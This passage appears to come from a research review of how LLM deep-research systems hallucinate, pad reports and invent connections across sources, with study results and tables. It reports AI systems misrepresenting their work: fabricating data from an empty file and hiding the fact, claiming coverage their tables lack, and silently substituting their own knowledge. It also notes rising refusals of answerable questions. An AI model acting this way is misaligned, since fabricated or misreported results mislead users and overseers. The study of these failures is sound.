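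Newer models may have the same weakness. Berenstein (2025), in *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, reports that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted hallucination little or no better than their predecessors, but gives no separate results for brevity. In an easier test, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life, and several, including the GPT-5 family, made no errors. He did not vary the length of the answers, and one person's biography is a small sample.

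Training a model to be brief can harm its accuracy more than the brevity itself does. *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation* (2026) trained a small clinical model to shorten its answers under three levels of pressure. Mild pressure cut the average answer from 256 tokens to 70 and raised accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 40.8% to 44.0%. The strongest pressure cut the average only slightly further, to 65 tokens, but accuracy fell to 4.6%. A difference of five tokens can hardly explain that drop, so the training itself must have harmed the model.

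Longer answers cover more. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) counted how many of the known arguments on 28 topics each model mentioned. With a limit of 1,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 881 words and Grok 4 averaged 280, and Claude's coverage was 8.7% higher, mainly because of the extra length. Without a limit, average answers ranged from 181 words for Grok 4 to 441 for Kimi K3. A minimum of 400 words would therefore more than double Grok 4's usual answer, while Kimi K3's average already exceeds it. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that the same request for brevity shortened large models' answers by 60% and small models' by 15%. A developer who changes the model behind a report prompt may therefore need to change the length target too.

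## Combining many documents and inventing links between them

Even in a short report, a model can make mistakes when it combines findings from several sources. It has to keep track of who found what and under which conditions, and judge whether the findings are related. An instruction to use every source makes this harder because it brings in more unrelated findings.

### How merging goes wrong

Irrelevant text can make a model's work worse even if the model never repeats it. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites an older experiment in which adding irrelevant clauses to math problems lowered models' performance by up to 65%. Writing a report is a different task, but it also requires the model to ignore text that only looks relevant.

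Models tend to drop qualifiers when they summarize a summary. Suppose a survey of 50 night nurses at one hospital found that 40% reported sleeping under six hours. A first summary might say that 40% of the hospital's night nurses sleep under six hours, and a summary of that summary might say that 40% of nurses do, which the survey doesn't support.

The model may also invent a link between facts to make the text cohere. Suppose its notes say that a city planted 2,000 trees in 2023 and that asthma admissions fell in 2024. It might write, "The city planted 2,000 trees in 2023, and asthma admissions therefore fell the next year." Both facts are correct, but no source supports the claim that the trees caused the fall in admissions.

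The number of possible links grows faster than the number of findings. With n findings there are n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 12 notes make 66 pairs, and the 36 notes that ORKG's program can pass to its writer make 630. A model will never try to link most of them, but each irrelevant note it has to include gives it more chances to make a false link.

### Tracing a mistake to one agent

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for the step that introduces a mistake by comparing each agent's output with the material it had received. They assumed this material was correct, so an agent that faithfully repeated another agent's mistake passed the test.

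For each sentence that needs a citation, a judge model (GPT-5 mini) looks for supporting passages in the agent's input. The sentence either passes or gets one of four labels:

- Hallucination: the input does not fully support the sentence.
- Uncited input reliance: the input supports the sentence, but only with the help of passages that had no citation.
- Uncited output: cited passages support the sentence, but the agent gives no citation.
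- Insufficient citations: the agent gives a citation but leaves out a source that the sentence needs.

Only the first label means the content is unsupported; the other three describe faults in the citations. In the asthma example, the judge would find both facts in the input but nothing to support "therefore", so it should label the sentence a hallucination. An invented number would get the same label, so the results don't show how many hallucinations were invented connections.

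To trace a mistake in a final report, the program first checks the sentence from the agent that wrote the report. If the sentence fails the test, the program attributes the mistake to that agent and stops. If it passes, the program tests the agent that supplied the supporting passage, and continues backwards until it finds a mistake or reaches an original document.

Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to the three highest-ranked open-source systems on a benchmark of research reports: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent, and TrajectoryKit. In each system, searcher agents extract or summarize material from web pages, research agents turn it into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that writes the chapters. Each system answered 20 questions, and for each question the judge checked up to ten sentences from each type of agent. The table gives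 the share of sentences with a mistake or, in the first row, the share of copied passages with one.

| Step | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying passages from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarizing one document | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarizing all documents from one search | 62.0% | – | – |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Writing a chapter | – | 61.6% | – |
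| Assembling the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that handled one document at a time made few mistakes, but AI-Q's searcher had an error rate of 62.0% when it summarized everything a search returned. ORKG's program makes its notes in much the same way, so AI-Q's result is a reason to worry about them, although nobody has measured their error rate.

Part of the difference comes from how the test works. A copied passage can fail only by losing necessary context, and an agent that reads one document can hardly cite the wrong one. The agents also ran on different models, but the weakest model in MS-Agent, GPT-5 nano, made one mistake in 110 sentences when summarizing single documents, while the stronger GPT-5 mini made mistakes in 61.6% of its chapter sentences. Hallucinations accounted for 78% of those mistakes, or about 48% of all the chapter sentences checked. TrajectoryKit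 used the same small model throughout, and its error rate rose from 14.9% for single documents to 50.0% for notes and 92.5% for the final report. Combining material therefore seems harder than summarizing one page, although the tasks differ in other ways too.

### Hallucinations and citation faults

In AI-Q, hallucinations made up 79% of the research agents' mistakes and 31% of the orchestrator's. None of the mistakes by MS-Agent's orchestrator were hallucinations. Hirsch and colleagues think this is probably because both systems run their orchestrators on stronger models. In TrajectoryKit, where all the agents use the same model, hallucinations were the main problem at every step.

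In the final reports, the citations supported 58.7% of AI-Q's claims, 28.5% of MS-Agent's and 7.1% of TrajectoryKit's. Most of the errors in the first two systems' reports were citation faults. For example, MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the ID numbers of internal notes instead of web pages. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports and 11% in MS-Agent's were hallucinations, compared with 95% in TrajectoryKit's. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often attached a made-up statistic to a real source.

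The program attributed 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports to the orchestrator and only 14.8% to the research agents, even though the research agents made mistakes far more often. One reason is that the program traces errors backwards and stops at the first faulty agent, so if both agents got a sentence wrong, it counts only the orchestrator's mistake. Another is that the orchestrator doesn't use everything in the notes. An instruction to include every note would prevent it from leaving out the bad ones.

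Some errors did pass through several agents. In one case, a searcher made up a claim, and the research agent and the orchestrator repeated it faithfully. In another, the orchestrator reworded a research agent's made-up claim in more general terms and kept its citations.

The judge is accurate enough to measure the large differences but not small ones. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, its labels matched the human annotators' 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62.

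Hirsch and colleagues then tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the research notes with extracts from the pages the notes cited. The other added a line to the orchestrator's prompt: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
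| Added line in the prompt | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Each change raised recall by about 5 percentage points, but the standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so these gains could be due to chance. The gain in precision from using extracts is somewhat more convincing. With the added line, the orchestrator's share of the errors fell from 84.7% to 77.0%, as one would expect if it cited more carefully.

Unlike an instruction to use every source, the added line tells the writer to leave something out. The quality score did not fall. But the line excludes only uncited information, so a writer could still pad the report with irrelevant but properly cited sources.

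### Topics and agreements that the documents do not contain

A request to combine documents can also fail when the documents contain nothing on the topic. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) gave five models sets of two to ten news articles or conversations and asked them to list what the documents said about one subtopic. In 250 cases, the researchers chose a related subtopic that was absent from the documents. The prompt told the models to answer "No insights found" if there was nothing relevant.

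GPT-3.5 Turbo still wrote a summary up to 79.35% of the time, and GPT-4o up to 44%. Llama 3.1 70B did best, declining in 71% of the news cases. The models were more likely to write a summary when given more documents, perhaps because a larger set is more likely to contain something that resembles the missing topic. All five models are now old, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

Belem and colleagues also report that up to 45% of the points in summaries of news, and up to 75% in summaries of conversations, were hallucinated. These figures include more than fabrications, because they counted every point that matched nothing on a list of expected findings. When they read more than 700 points from summaries of two documents, most of the faulty ones were off-topic, repetitive or too general to be useful. In the news summaries, fabrications made up at most 9% of each model's errors.

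Lost qualifiers were more common than fabrications. Depending on the model, 9% to 37% of the errors in news summaries misrepresented a detail, for example by turning one person's opinion into a general claim. The models wrote these summaries directly from the original articles, whereas in a research system a model may summarize the same material two or three times.

In another version of the test, the models had to list only findings that appeared in more than one document. Their summaries were appropriately shorter, but the share of faulty items rose by 10.5 percentage points for news and 4.2 for conversations. In a sample of the news summaries that the researchers read, 59% to 67% of the errors, depending on the model, were findings from only one of the two documents.

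If a report presents a finding as shared when only one source contains it, the report has invented a connection, because readers will believe that a second source confirms the finding. GPT Researcher's argument for reading many sites therefore depends on the model being able to tell which findings recur across them. Experts who read complete reports have also found false consensus.

Adding documents did not always make the summaries less accurate. As the number rose from two to ten, the share of faulty points changed by no more than about 5 percentage points for most models, and rose by less than 10 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Adding documents mainly led these models to miss more of the relevant findings when the documents covered the topic, and to write unwanted summaries when they didn't.

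### Two long-context tests with opposite results

Two newer experiments tested whether models invent answers when the documents don't contain any, and whether they do so more often when there is more text. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) found that invented answers usually became more common as the text grew. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) found no invented answers at any length. Both studies used fictional documents generated by a program, so their contents were known exactly and the models could not have seen them in training.

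| | March 2026 test | July 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 35 open-weight models | Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models |
| Documents | Leases, sales reports and staff evaluations | Entries on solar systems, guilds and creatures |
| Amount of text | 32,000 to 200,000 tokens | 2,000 to 512,000 tokens (128,000 for three models) |
| Missing information | Someone or something that appears nowhere, or a detail that one document lacks | A detail never given about something that does appear |
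| Invented answers | 1–78% at 32,000 tokens, 10–70% at 200,000 | 0 of 5,760 |

Roig's percentages are from the temperature setting (which controls how random a model's answers are) at which each model invented the fewest answers. Only 11 of the 35 models could read 200,000 tokens, so the ranges in the table don't compare the same models. But all 11 invented more answers at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000. For example, the rate rose from 7.0% to 10.3% for Qwen3 Next 80B and from 7.0% to 69.5% for GLM 4.6. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the rate rose for 19 of 26 models and fell for 7.

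As the input grew, accuracy fell most on questions that required combining documents. With 32,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B correctly answered 93% of questions, whether they concerned one document or several. With 200,000 tokens, it correctly answered 82% of the questions about one document but only 61% of those about several, such as how many leases a landlord had.

A model can also be good at finding facts in documents and still make up answers. With 32,000 tokens to read, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air both found about 90% of the facts that were in a single document. When the answer did not exist, Llama made one up 49.5% of the time and GLM did so 3.4% of the time. A test made up only of questions about facts in the documents would not show this difference.

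Eliav's models also refused to answer more often as the text got longer. He asked them questions that contained a false statement, such as the wrong width for a star, which they could have corrected from the documents. Claude Haiku refused none of these questions at 2,000 tokens and 89.6% at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5's refusal rate rose unevenly from 15.4% at 2,000 tokens to 78.8% at 512,000.

A model that refuses most questions will also refuse those with no answer, so the lack of invented answers at the longest lengths may not show that the models checked the text, as Eliav acknowledges. But frequent refusal can't explain the results at 2,000 tokens, where the models answered nearly all the ordinary questions correctly and still invented nothing about the missing facts.

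The two experiments' results could differ because of the models, since no model appears to have been in both. Roig tested no Claude or Gemini models. But neither of the two open-weight Qwen models in Eliav's test invented an answer, whereas the Qwen models in Roig's test did so at least 7% of the time. Newer training may explain the gap between the Qwen models.

The questions also differed. A model only has to find a guild's entry to learn that it gives no motto, but it has to search the whole text to learn that a person appears nowhere, and that search gets harder as the text grows. Some of Roig's questions did ask for a detail missing from a particular document, such as the pet deposit in a lease without a pet clause, but he combines the two kinds of question in his results.

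The form of the answer may also matter. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, which describes Roig's method, gives "Reply with only the number" as an example of the instructions attached to questions. If the number doesn't exist, this instruction creates a slot the model must fill, like those in Usman's forms, even though the scoring accepts "Unknown". Eliav's paper doesn't give the wording of his prompts, so we can't compare them. Running the same models on both sets of questions, with and without such an instruction, would show which difference matters.

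Neither experiment told the models to use all the text. The models could decline to answer, and Eliav's often did. A writer told to use every source has less freedom to decline, so Eliav's result doesn't show that the instruction would be harmless.

### Seeing patterns in unrelated facts

Models may tend to infer connections even when nobody asks for them. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) adapted three psychological tests and gave them to nine models and to 100 people per test.

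The test closest to report writing used two short stories in which events might or might not be connected. One included a surge in emails and a promotion decision, and the other included business owners who stayed in the same place and rising prices. People and models rated the connection from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain". People averaged 4.34, and the models averaged 5.37. GPT-5.2 gave 6.24, while a small DeepSeek model gave 4.14, below the human average.

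The models' ratings did change with the evidence. When Mai and colleagues changed the order of events to make a connection unlikely, the average ratings of the four models they retested fell to between 2.6 and 2.7. When they added direct evidence of a connection, the ratings rose to between 6.6 and 7.0. GPT-5.2 rated the ambiguous stories much closer to the stories with direct evidence than to those where a connection was unlikely. Judging ambiguous events this way could lead a model to write "therefore" between two events that happened one after the other.

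In the other two tests, participants read good and bad reports about two groups and chose between them. The larger group had more reports but the same ratio of good to bad. For example, one community had 18 good reports and 8 bad ones, and the other had 9 and 4. People chose a teammate from the smaller community 46% of the time, and the models did so only 15% of the time. When choosing a company to invest in, people chose the smaller one 40% of the time and the models 31%, although Gemma 2 9B chose it 66% of the time.

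Mai and colleagues interpret a preference for the larger group as an illusory pattern. But a careful investor might reasonably prefer the company with more information, so these choices are weaker evidence than the stories. Caution doesn't fully explain the choices, though, because most of the models tested still preferred the larger group when its share of good reports was slightly lower.

Asking the models to reason step by step helped only partly. In the story test, their average rating was still 11% higher than people's. None of the tests involved sources, citations or a report, so they show a tendency that could lead models to invent connections, but not how often it does.

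### Overstating how closely a paper matches

Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested how models judge the overlap between a research question and earlier work, a connection that matters in research reports. He asked six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions from newly accepted machine learning papers. The papers that answered these questions had appeared after the models' training, and he kept them out of the evidence.

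One question was whether a model could use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they would share. GPT-6 Sol answered, "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." The paper it cited studied other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history. The paper was relevant, but GPT-6 Sol overstated how much of the question it answered.

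When Zyskind gave all six models the same papers, they claimed 38 times that a paper answered a question or differed from it in only one main respect. In an independent check, GPT-6 Astra, one of the six models, rejected 26 of these claims (68%). When the models searched for papers themselves, it rejected 34 of 43. The 68% figure is very uncertain because it is based on so few claims (95% interval: 38% to 100%).

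The models could recognize most of these mistakes. When Zyskind asked them to check the supplied papers separately, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong claims and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. They could also usually identify the questions as open. After its own search, GPT-6 Astra gave the correct yes-or-no answer on this point for 98% of the questions, but only 8% of its ordinary answers made clear that the question was open. The problem therefore seems to arise largely when the model explains what it has read.

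Across 22 models given the same papers, those with higher scores on a general benchmark judged more accurately whether a question was open, but had a larger gap between that judgment and what they wrote.

The most relevant paper caused many of the misleading answers. When Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that shared only the general topic, in a separate set of open questions, the share of answers that made an open question sound partly studied, or left its status unclear, fell from 61% to 33%. Removing irrelevant sources would therefore not prevent every false link, because a relevant source gives the model more real similarities to exaggerate.

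Zyskind got clearer answers by having a program assemble them. The program first stated the model's separate yes-or-no judgment, then used the model's own checks of the papers to explain what the closest one left unanswered. For GPT-6 Astra, this raised the share of answers that clearly called an open question open from 8% to 95%. Across all six models, with the same papers, the share rose from 52% to 92%. Telling the models to state their judgment first raised the six-model share only to 63%, because they went on to describe the earlier papers in a way that made the question sound partly answered.

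## What audits of complete reports found

No published trial appears to have tested the effect of the instruction to use every source separately from other instructions. The closest evidence comes from an experiment that changed a different instruction, to finish the report whatever happened.

### An order to finish

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models research tasks that nobody could complete honestly. In one, the model was to analyze industrial sensor readings, but the data file contained only column headings. The right response was to stop and report that the data were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead reported loading 2,400 rows, named four machines that were not in the file, and drew up a maintenance schedule.

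The researchers ran three tasks with missing data under two versions of the prompt. One version told the model not to stop, ask questions or report failure before it had written the report, and the other left these instructions out. Each model did each task three times under each version, for 63 runs per version.

Removing the order hardly changed how often the models completed the task with made-up data (36 runs with the order, 35 without it). But the models hid the fabrication in 13 runs with the order and only 2 without it. They usually made the same choice in all three repeats, so 63 runs provide less evidence than 63 separate tests would, but the drop in hidden fabrication is still large.

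A prompt can therefore affect whether a report discloses a gap, even if the model fills it either way. An instruction to use every source is much milder than this order, because the writer can still say that a source contains nothing relevant. The result matters most for developers who combine that instruction with a ban on incomplete sections.

Three other tasks tested whether models would mistake a correlation for a cause. In one, a retailer set its advertising budget as a fixed share of the previous month's sales, so higher sales led to more advertising even if advertising had no effect on sales. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a code comment about correcting for this, but abandoned the correction and reported a return on advertising of about 1,099%. Annotators found problems in 11 of the 21 runs on these tasks. Yang and colleagues didn't repeat the tasks without the instruction to finish, so we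 can't tell whether that instruction contributed to the problems.

### More searching

A system that searches more has more sources to fit into its report. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls (searches and similar actions) per report. A judge model compared each cited sentence with the page it cited. The table shows the share of citations whose page supported the facts in the sentence.

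| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every setting, at least 92% of the citations led to a working page on the right topic, so a reader who only clicked the links would not have noticed a problem.

This is the strongest evidence from complete reports that gathering more material can make them less faithful. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. Overload may explain the later decline, but GPT-5.4's largest drop came between 2 and 10 calls, and 10 calls probably don't return too much text for the model to handle. Another possible explanation for that drop is that a model with only two calls attempts fewer and easier claims.

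The size of the effect is also uncertain. The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each percentage, and Claude's results at 10 calls could have come from as few as 39 citations. The scoring program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If the deeper searches led to longer passages with one citation at the end, more sentences would fail for that reason alone. Seo and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with a lower failure rate in responses that had more citations.

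*Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* found no relationship between the number of relevant papers the assistant retrieved and the number its reports cited. For half of the questions, the report cited more papers than the search had marked as relevant. The assistant evidently adds and drops papers while it writes, and an instruction to use every source would limit this selection.

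### Three reviews of the same 102 articles

In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) compared broad and selective reports written from the same sources. The topic was the Spanish plume, a weather pattern in which warm, dry air from Spain flows over moist air and can lead to severe storms in western Europe. An earlier human-written review of 102 articles that use the term classed 18 as substantial, because they discuss the plume or rely on it in their argument, and 84 as passing mentions.

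The researchers gave all 102 articles to three tools: Google's NotebookLM, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5). Each tool wrote a review organized around ten themes. In the prompt, the researchers required a source and page number for every claim, banned outside knowledge, and told the tools to give analytical studies more weight than passing mentions. They did not require the tools to use every article, so each tool chose how many to cite.

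Two experts then rated each theme from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including veracity, without knowing which tool had written which review. Expert A had led the earlier review, and Expert B is a storm researcher who had not worked on it. Both are coauthors of the new study.

| | Codex | NotebookLM | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 3,919 | 3,624 | 7,480 |
| Articles cited | 27 | 41 | 79 |
| Substantial articles cited (of 18) | 13 | 16 | 18 |
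| Substantial share of articles cited | 48% | 39% | 23% |
| Veracity, Expert A | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Veracity, Expert B | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Expert A gave the broadest review the highest veracity score, while Expert B gave it the lowest. Expert B's three scores were so close, though, that they hardly separate the tools. Across all their ratings, the two experts gave the same score only 24% of the time. This study therefore provides no good evidence that citing more articles made a review more or less accurate.

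The ratings could also miss an increase in errors, because they reflect a general impression of each theme and don't count its mistakes. Longer texts tend to contain more mistakes, and Expert A remarked that the length of Claude's review gave it "more opportunities to get it wrong."

Claude's breadth helped it cite all 18 substantial articles. Codex cited 13, and four of the five it missed were published since 2020. But Claude cited 79 articles in total, and a random choice of 79 would include about 14 of the substantial ones. Codex cited 27, and a random choice of 27 would include about 5. Codex was therefore much better at selecting articles, although it left out recent work that a reader would want.

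Claude also cited 61 passing mentions. Some of these citations may be padding, but an article that mentions the plume only once can still be a good source for when a storm occurred or how large its hail was. Al Kalbani and colleagues did not assess whether each citation was needed.

### Judging every article separately

In a separate task, the tools had to make a database with one row for each of the 102 articles, which is closer to an instruction to use every source than the reviews were. All three correctly identified the 18 substantial articles, but Codex also classed 79% of the passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 77% and Claude 40%.

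Codex overrated the most articles in the database but cited the fewest passing mentions in its review. A model may therefore select sources well when it writes a whole report, even if it overrates them when classifying them one at a time. This matters for systems that take notes on each source separately and then tell the writer to include every note.

The database also had a column for whether an article described a prefrontal trough, an area of low pressure ahead of a cold front. The human reviewers marked seven articles as describing one. NotebookLM identified six of the seven but also reported a trough in 33 other articles. Codex identified only one of the seven but reported no troughs in other articles. Some of NotebookLM's 33 additional troughs may be real, because the researchers counted any difference from the human database as an error.

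Required quotations caused less trouble. Codex and Claude copied every quotation in their databases word for word, and Codex left out the quotation for two articles where it found no mention in the main text. NotebookLM altered the wording of 7 of its 101 quotations. Its review used only two quotations, and both were wrong. It attributed one to an article that doesn't contain it, when the sentence came from a referee's comment on the manuscript.

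### Consensus on request

One of the ten themes was "areas of agreement". The prompt told the tools not to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it, and gave them a sentence to use when the evidence was insufficient. All three still described agreement more confidently than the articles justified. NotebookLM reported "absolute consensus" and called the plume the main driver of Europe's most severe summer storms. Expert B challenged both statements.

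The theme probably encouraged this invented connection, because a heading for areas of agreement implies that some exist, much as Yang's prompts implied a certain number of grammatical errors. The breadth of the reviews is a less likely cause, since Codex made the same mistake with 27 articles as Claude did with 79. The evidence consists of the experts' comments, though, and nobody counted the overstatements.

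Another mistake came from the articles. One tool described the plume as a warm, moist layer, as several of the articles do, but the term originally meant the dry air above the moist layer. The tool was faithful to its sources but inaccurate. Because the error appears in several articles, it also weakens GPT Researcher's argument for trusting what recurs across many sources.

The strict prompt may have made the reviews less insightful. Expert B gave all three reviews between 2.3 and 2.5 for insight and called the text "fine, but quite uninsightful". Al Kalbani and colleagues partly blame their prompt, which discouraged unsupported statements in several ways but never asked for interpretation. They tested only one prompt on one topic and ran each tool once, so some of the differences between the tools may be due to chance.

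### Fabrication and repetition in about 1,000 reports

If padding and fabrication had the same cause, one might expect them in the same reports. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined which failures occur together in about 1,000 reports from deep research systems.

The researchers first had five language models read records of the systems' work and name the failures they found. Merging similar names left 51 concepts. Three human experts then labeled samples of the records in three rounds, discussed their disagreements, and helped reduce the concepts to 14 categories, called the Deep Research Failure Taxonomy (DEFT). To check the taxonomy, the researchers applied it to 36 records from two systems they had not used to build it, and needed no new categories.

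The table gives the categories most relevant to padding and fabrication.

| Category | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Fabricated content | 18.95% |
| Too little outside information gathered | 16.30% |
| Failure to verify sources | 8.72% |
| Poor integration of sources | 2.91% |
| Redundant content piled up | 2.51% |
| Disorganized structure | 2.26% |

Fabrication was the most common of the 14 failure categories, about 7.5 times as common as redundant piling. These figures are shares of the failures, so they don't show what proportion of reports had each fault. Redundant piling is narrower than padding because it covers repetition and filler but perhaps not irrelevant facts with correct citations. The shares for single categories are less certain because the researchers report agreement between a model's labels and human ones only for three broad groups of failures.

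The tasks come from FINDER, a benchmark of 100 research questions that Zhang and colleagues made by having experts add detailed requirements to the short questions of an earlier benchmark. For example, the expanded version of a question about the psychology of misinformation requires at least 6,000 words and at least 30 references from peer-reviewed journals. Most systems cited less accurately with the expanded prompts than with the short ones. This is consistent with the idea that more demands make citations less accurate, but the experts changed too much at once for the comparison to show which demands were responsible.

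Several of the published examples look like forced slots:

- One task required an essay on three investors with authoritative data. Kimi K2 gave one of them an audited annual return of 30.2% over 20 years, although he is a private investor whose results are generally not public.
- Another task required at least 25 tablet devices. MiroFlow's report claimed to cover more than 25, but its tables listed only 14.
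- Perplexity's system planned 11 chapters on chemicals that protect steel from corrosion, then discovered that it couldn't get the publication data it needed. It kept the outline and filled the chapters from its own knowledge.
- A report on AI in schools had to be at least 10,000 words long. OpenManus presented the same UNESCO and OECD guidelines in three different chapters with slightly changed wording.

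The first three systems made something up or made a false claim about their report, while the fourth repeated real material. We don't have reports on the same questions written without these demands, so we can't prove from these examples that the demands caused the faults.

### Why the two faults occur apart

Zhang and colleagues calculated how often the categories occurred together. Fabrication tended to accompany a failure to gather enough outside information, while redundant piling tended to occur with poor integration of sources and a disorganized structure. They conclude that "concise but false" reports are a different kind of failure from "verbose and disorganized" ones. But elsewhere they describe both fabrication and piling as leading to verbose reports, so the difference in length may be less clear.

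This is evidence that padding and fabrication don't simply increase together when a model is under pressure. A report with little padding may still contain many fabricated claims, and removing the padding won't necessarily remove them.

But the two faults could still have a common cause. A model that has to fill a slot might repeat real material if it has some and invent material if it has none, so the same demand could produce different faults in different reports. This would fit the experiments on lists and forms, in which models mostly copied real text when it was available and often invented content when it wasn't. DEFT can't confirm this explanation, because its reports come from different systems and tasks, and a system with a poor search tool might fabricate more regardless of the prompt.

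If the explanation is right, an instruction to use every source should mostly cause piling, because the writer has plenty of real material. Demanding 30 references when the search found only 10 should cause more fabrication. Invented connections could occur with either fault. DEFT has no category for them, so an annotator could count them as poor integration, weak analysis or fabrication.

### Asking an agent to improve its report

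Chen and colleagues, whose scores for first drafts appeared earlier, also tested the effect of demands made after a report was written by having the systems revise those drafts. They made one of three requests. The first simply asked the system to reflect on its report and revise it, the second asked it to add or correct one point that the draft had missed, and the third asked for a change of format, such as a summary at the top.

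The table gives the average number of claims supported by their cited pages, out of all claims in the report. A claim without a citation counts as unsupported.

| System | First draft | After reflection | After content request | After format request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 27.3 of 62.0 | 29.0 of 72.6 | 21.2 of 63.6 | 23.4 of 63.6 |
| OpenAI (o4-mini) | 20.6 of 64.0 | 16.1 of 62.1 | 11.4 of 55.5 | 13.3 of 62.9 |
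| Perplexity | 96.4 of 153.1 | 9.4 of 122.7 | 67.0 of 145.7 | 42.4 of 121.4 |
| DR Tulu | 43.0 of 84.5 | 41.4 of 83.3 | 42.4 of 87.3 | 44.8 of 85.4 |

LangChain's system comes closest to the fault that critics of exhaustive reports expect. After reflection, its reports contained on average 10.6 more claims but only 1.7 more supported claims. Uncited claims made up more than half of the increase. Coverage of the content that experts wanted also rose by 3.6 percentage points, so an evaluator who looked only at coverage would have called the revision an improvement.

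OpenAI's system did worst when asked for content. After a request about a single point, the number of supported claims fell by almost half, and citations fell from 15.2 to 8.6. Perplexity's system lost nearly all its supported claims after reflection, mainly because it usually dropped its citations. DR Tulu, an open system trained specifically to write research reports, hardly changed.

The format requests called for no new content, yet three of the four systems still lost supported claims, and Perplexity's lost more than it did after a content request. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from rewriting the report, whatever the reason. OpenAI's and LangChain's systems lost more after the content request than after the format request, but only by about two supported claims per report. The demand for content itself could explain at most that difference, and the two requests differ in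 other ways too.

The systems carried out more than 90% of the content requests, but on average they lost or weakened 31% of the points they had covered before. In one example, a first draft about the DeepSeek models cited dozens of numbered sources in the text. When asked to say more about one model's creative and specialized abilities, the system produced a revised report that still listed sources at the end but no longer cited them in the text.

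When a request named several missing points at once, the revised reports covered more and dropped fewer previously covered points than they did after smaller requests. This is some evidence against the idea that every additional demand makes a report worse, though it concerns coverage and not whether the claims had support.

The systems in this study ran on fairly small models. In a trial with ten questions, OpenAI's larger o3 model kept the same share of supported claims after a content request, but its coverage fell by 11.3 points. Ten questions are too few to show whether larger models revise more reliably.

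Chen and colleagues also tested more precise instructions on 75 questions, using GPT-4.1 to turn each request into a list of specific edits with an instruction to leave everything else unchanged. With an ordinary content request, DR Tulu's coverage rose by 0.6 points and its share of supported claims fell by 4.0. With the list, coverage rose by 3.4 points and the share of supported claims rose by 0.9, so at least one system could add material without becoming less faithful. OpenAI's system lost coverage with the ordinary request and gained 2.2 points with the list, but its share of cited claims that their sources supported still fell by 26.3 points, slightly more than without the list.

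## Report scores that reward quantity

When developers choose between two versions of a prompt, they usually compare benchmark scores instead of reading hundreds of labeled claims. If the score rises whenever a report cites more, they have a reason to keep an instruction to use every source, even if it doesn't help readers.

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that several later studies reuse, including *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* The benchmark has 100 research tasks from 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. It gives each system two kinds of score, RACE for the quality of the text and FACT for the citations.

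### Scoring the text without its citations

For each task, a judge model first assigns weights to comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. It then writes weighted criteria for each of these four qualities. Finally, it scores the report alongside a reference report on the same task, giving each a score from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The reference reports came from Google's Deep Research product in April 2025.

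The RACE score is 100 × T ÷ (T + R), where T is the report's weighted average and R is the reference's. A report that does as well as the reference gets 50.

For a task about investing in electric car charging stations, Du and colleagues give example weights of 0.30 for comprehensiveness, 0.35 for insight, 0.20 for instruction following and 0.15 for readability. Suppose a report and its reference both average 7 on each of these dimensions. The writer then adds material from more sources, which raises comprehensiveness to 8 and lowers readability to 6. The weighted average becomes 7.15, and the RACE score rises from 50 to 50.5. The gain is small, but only 1.9 points separated the two best systems in the original results.

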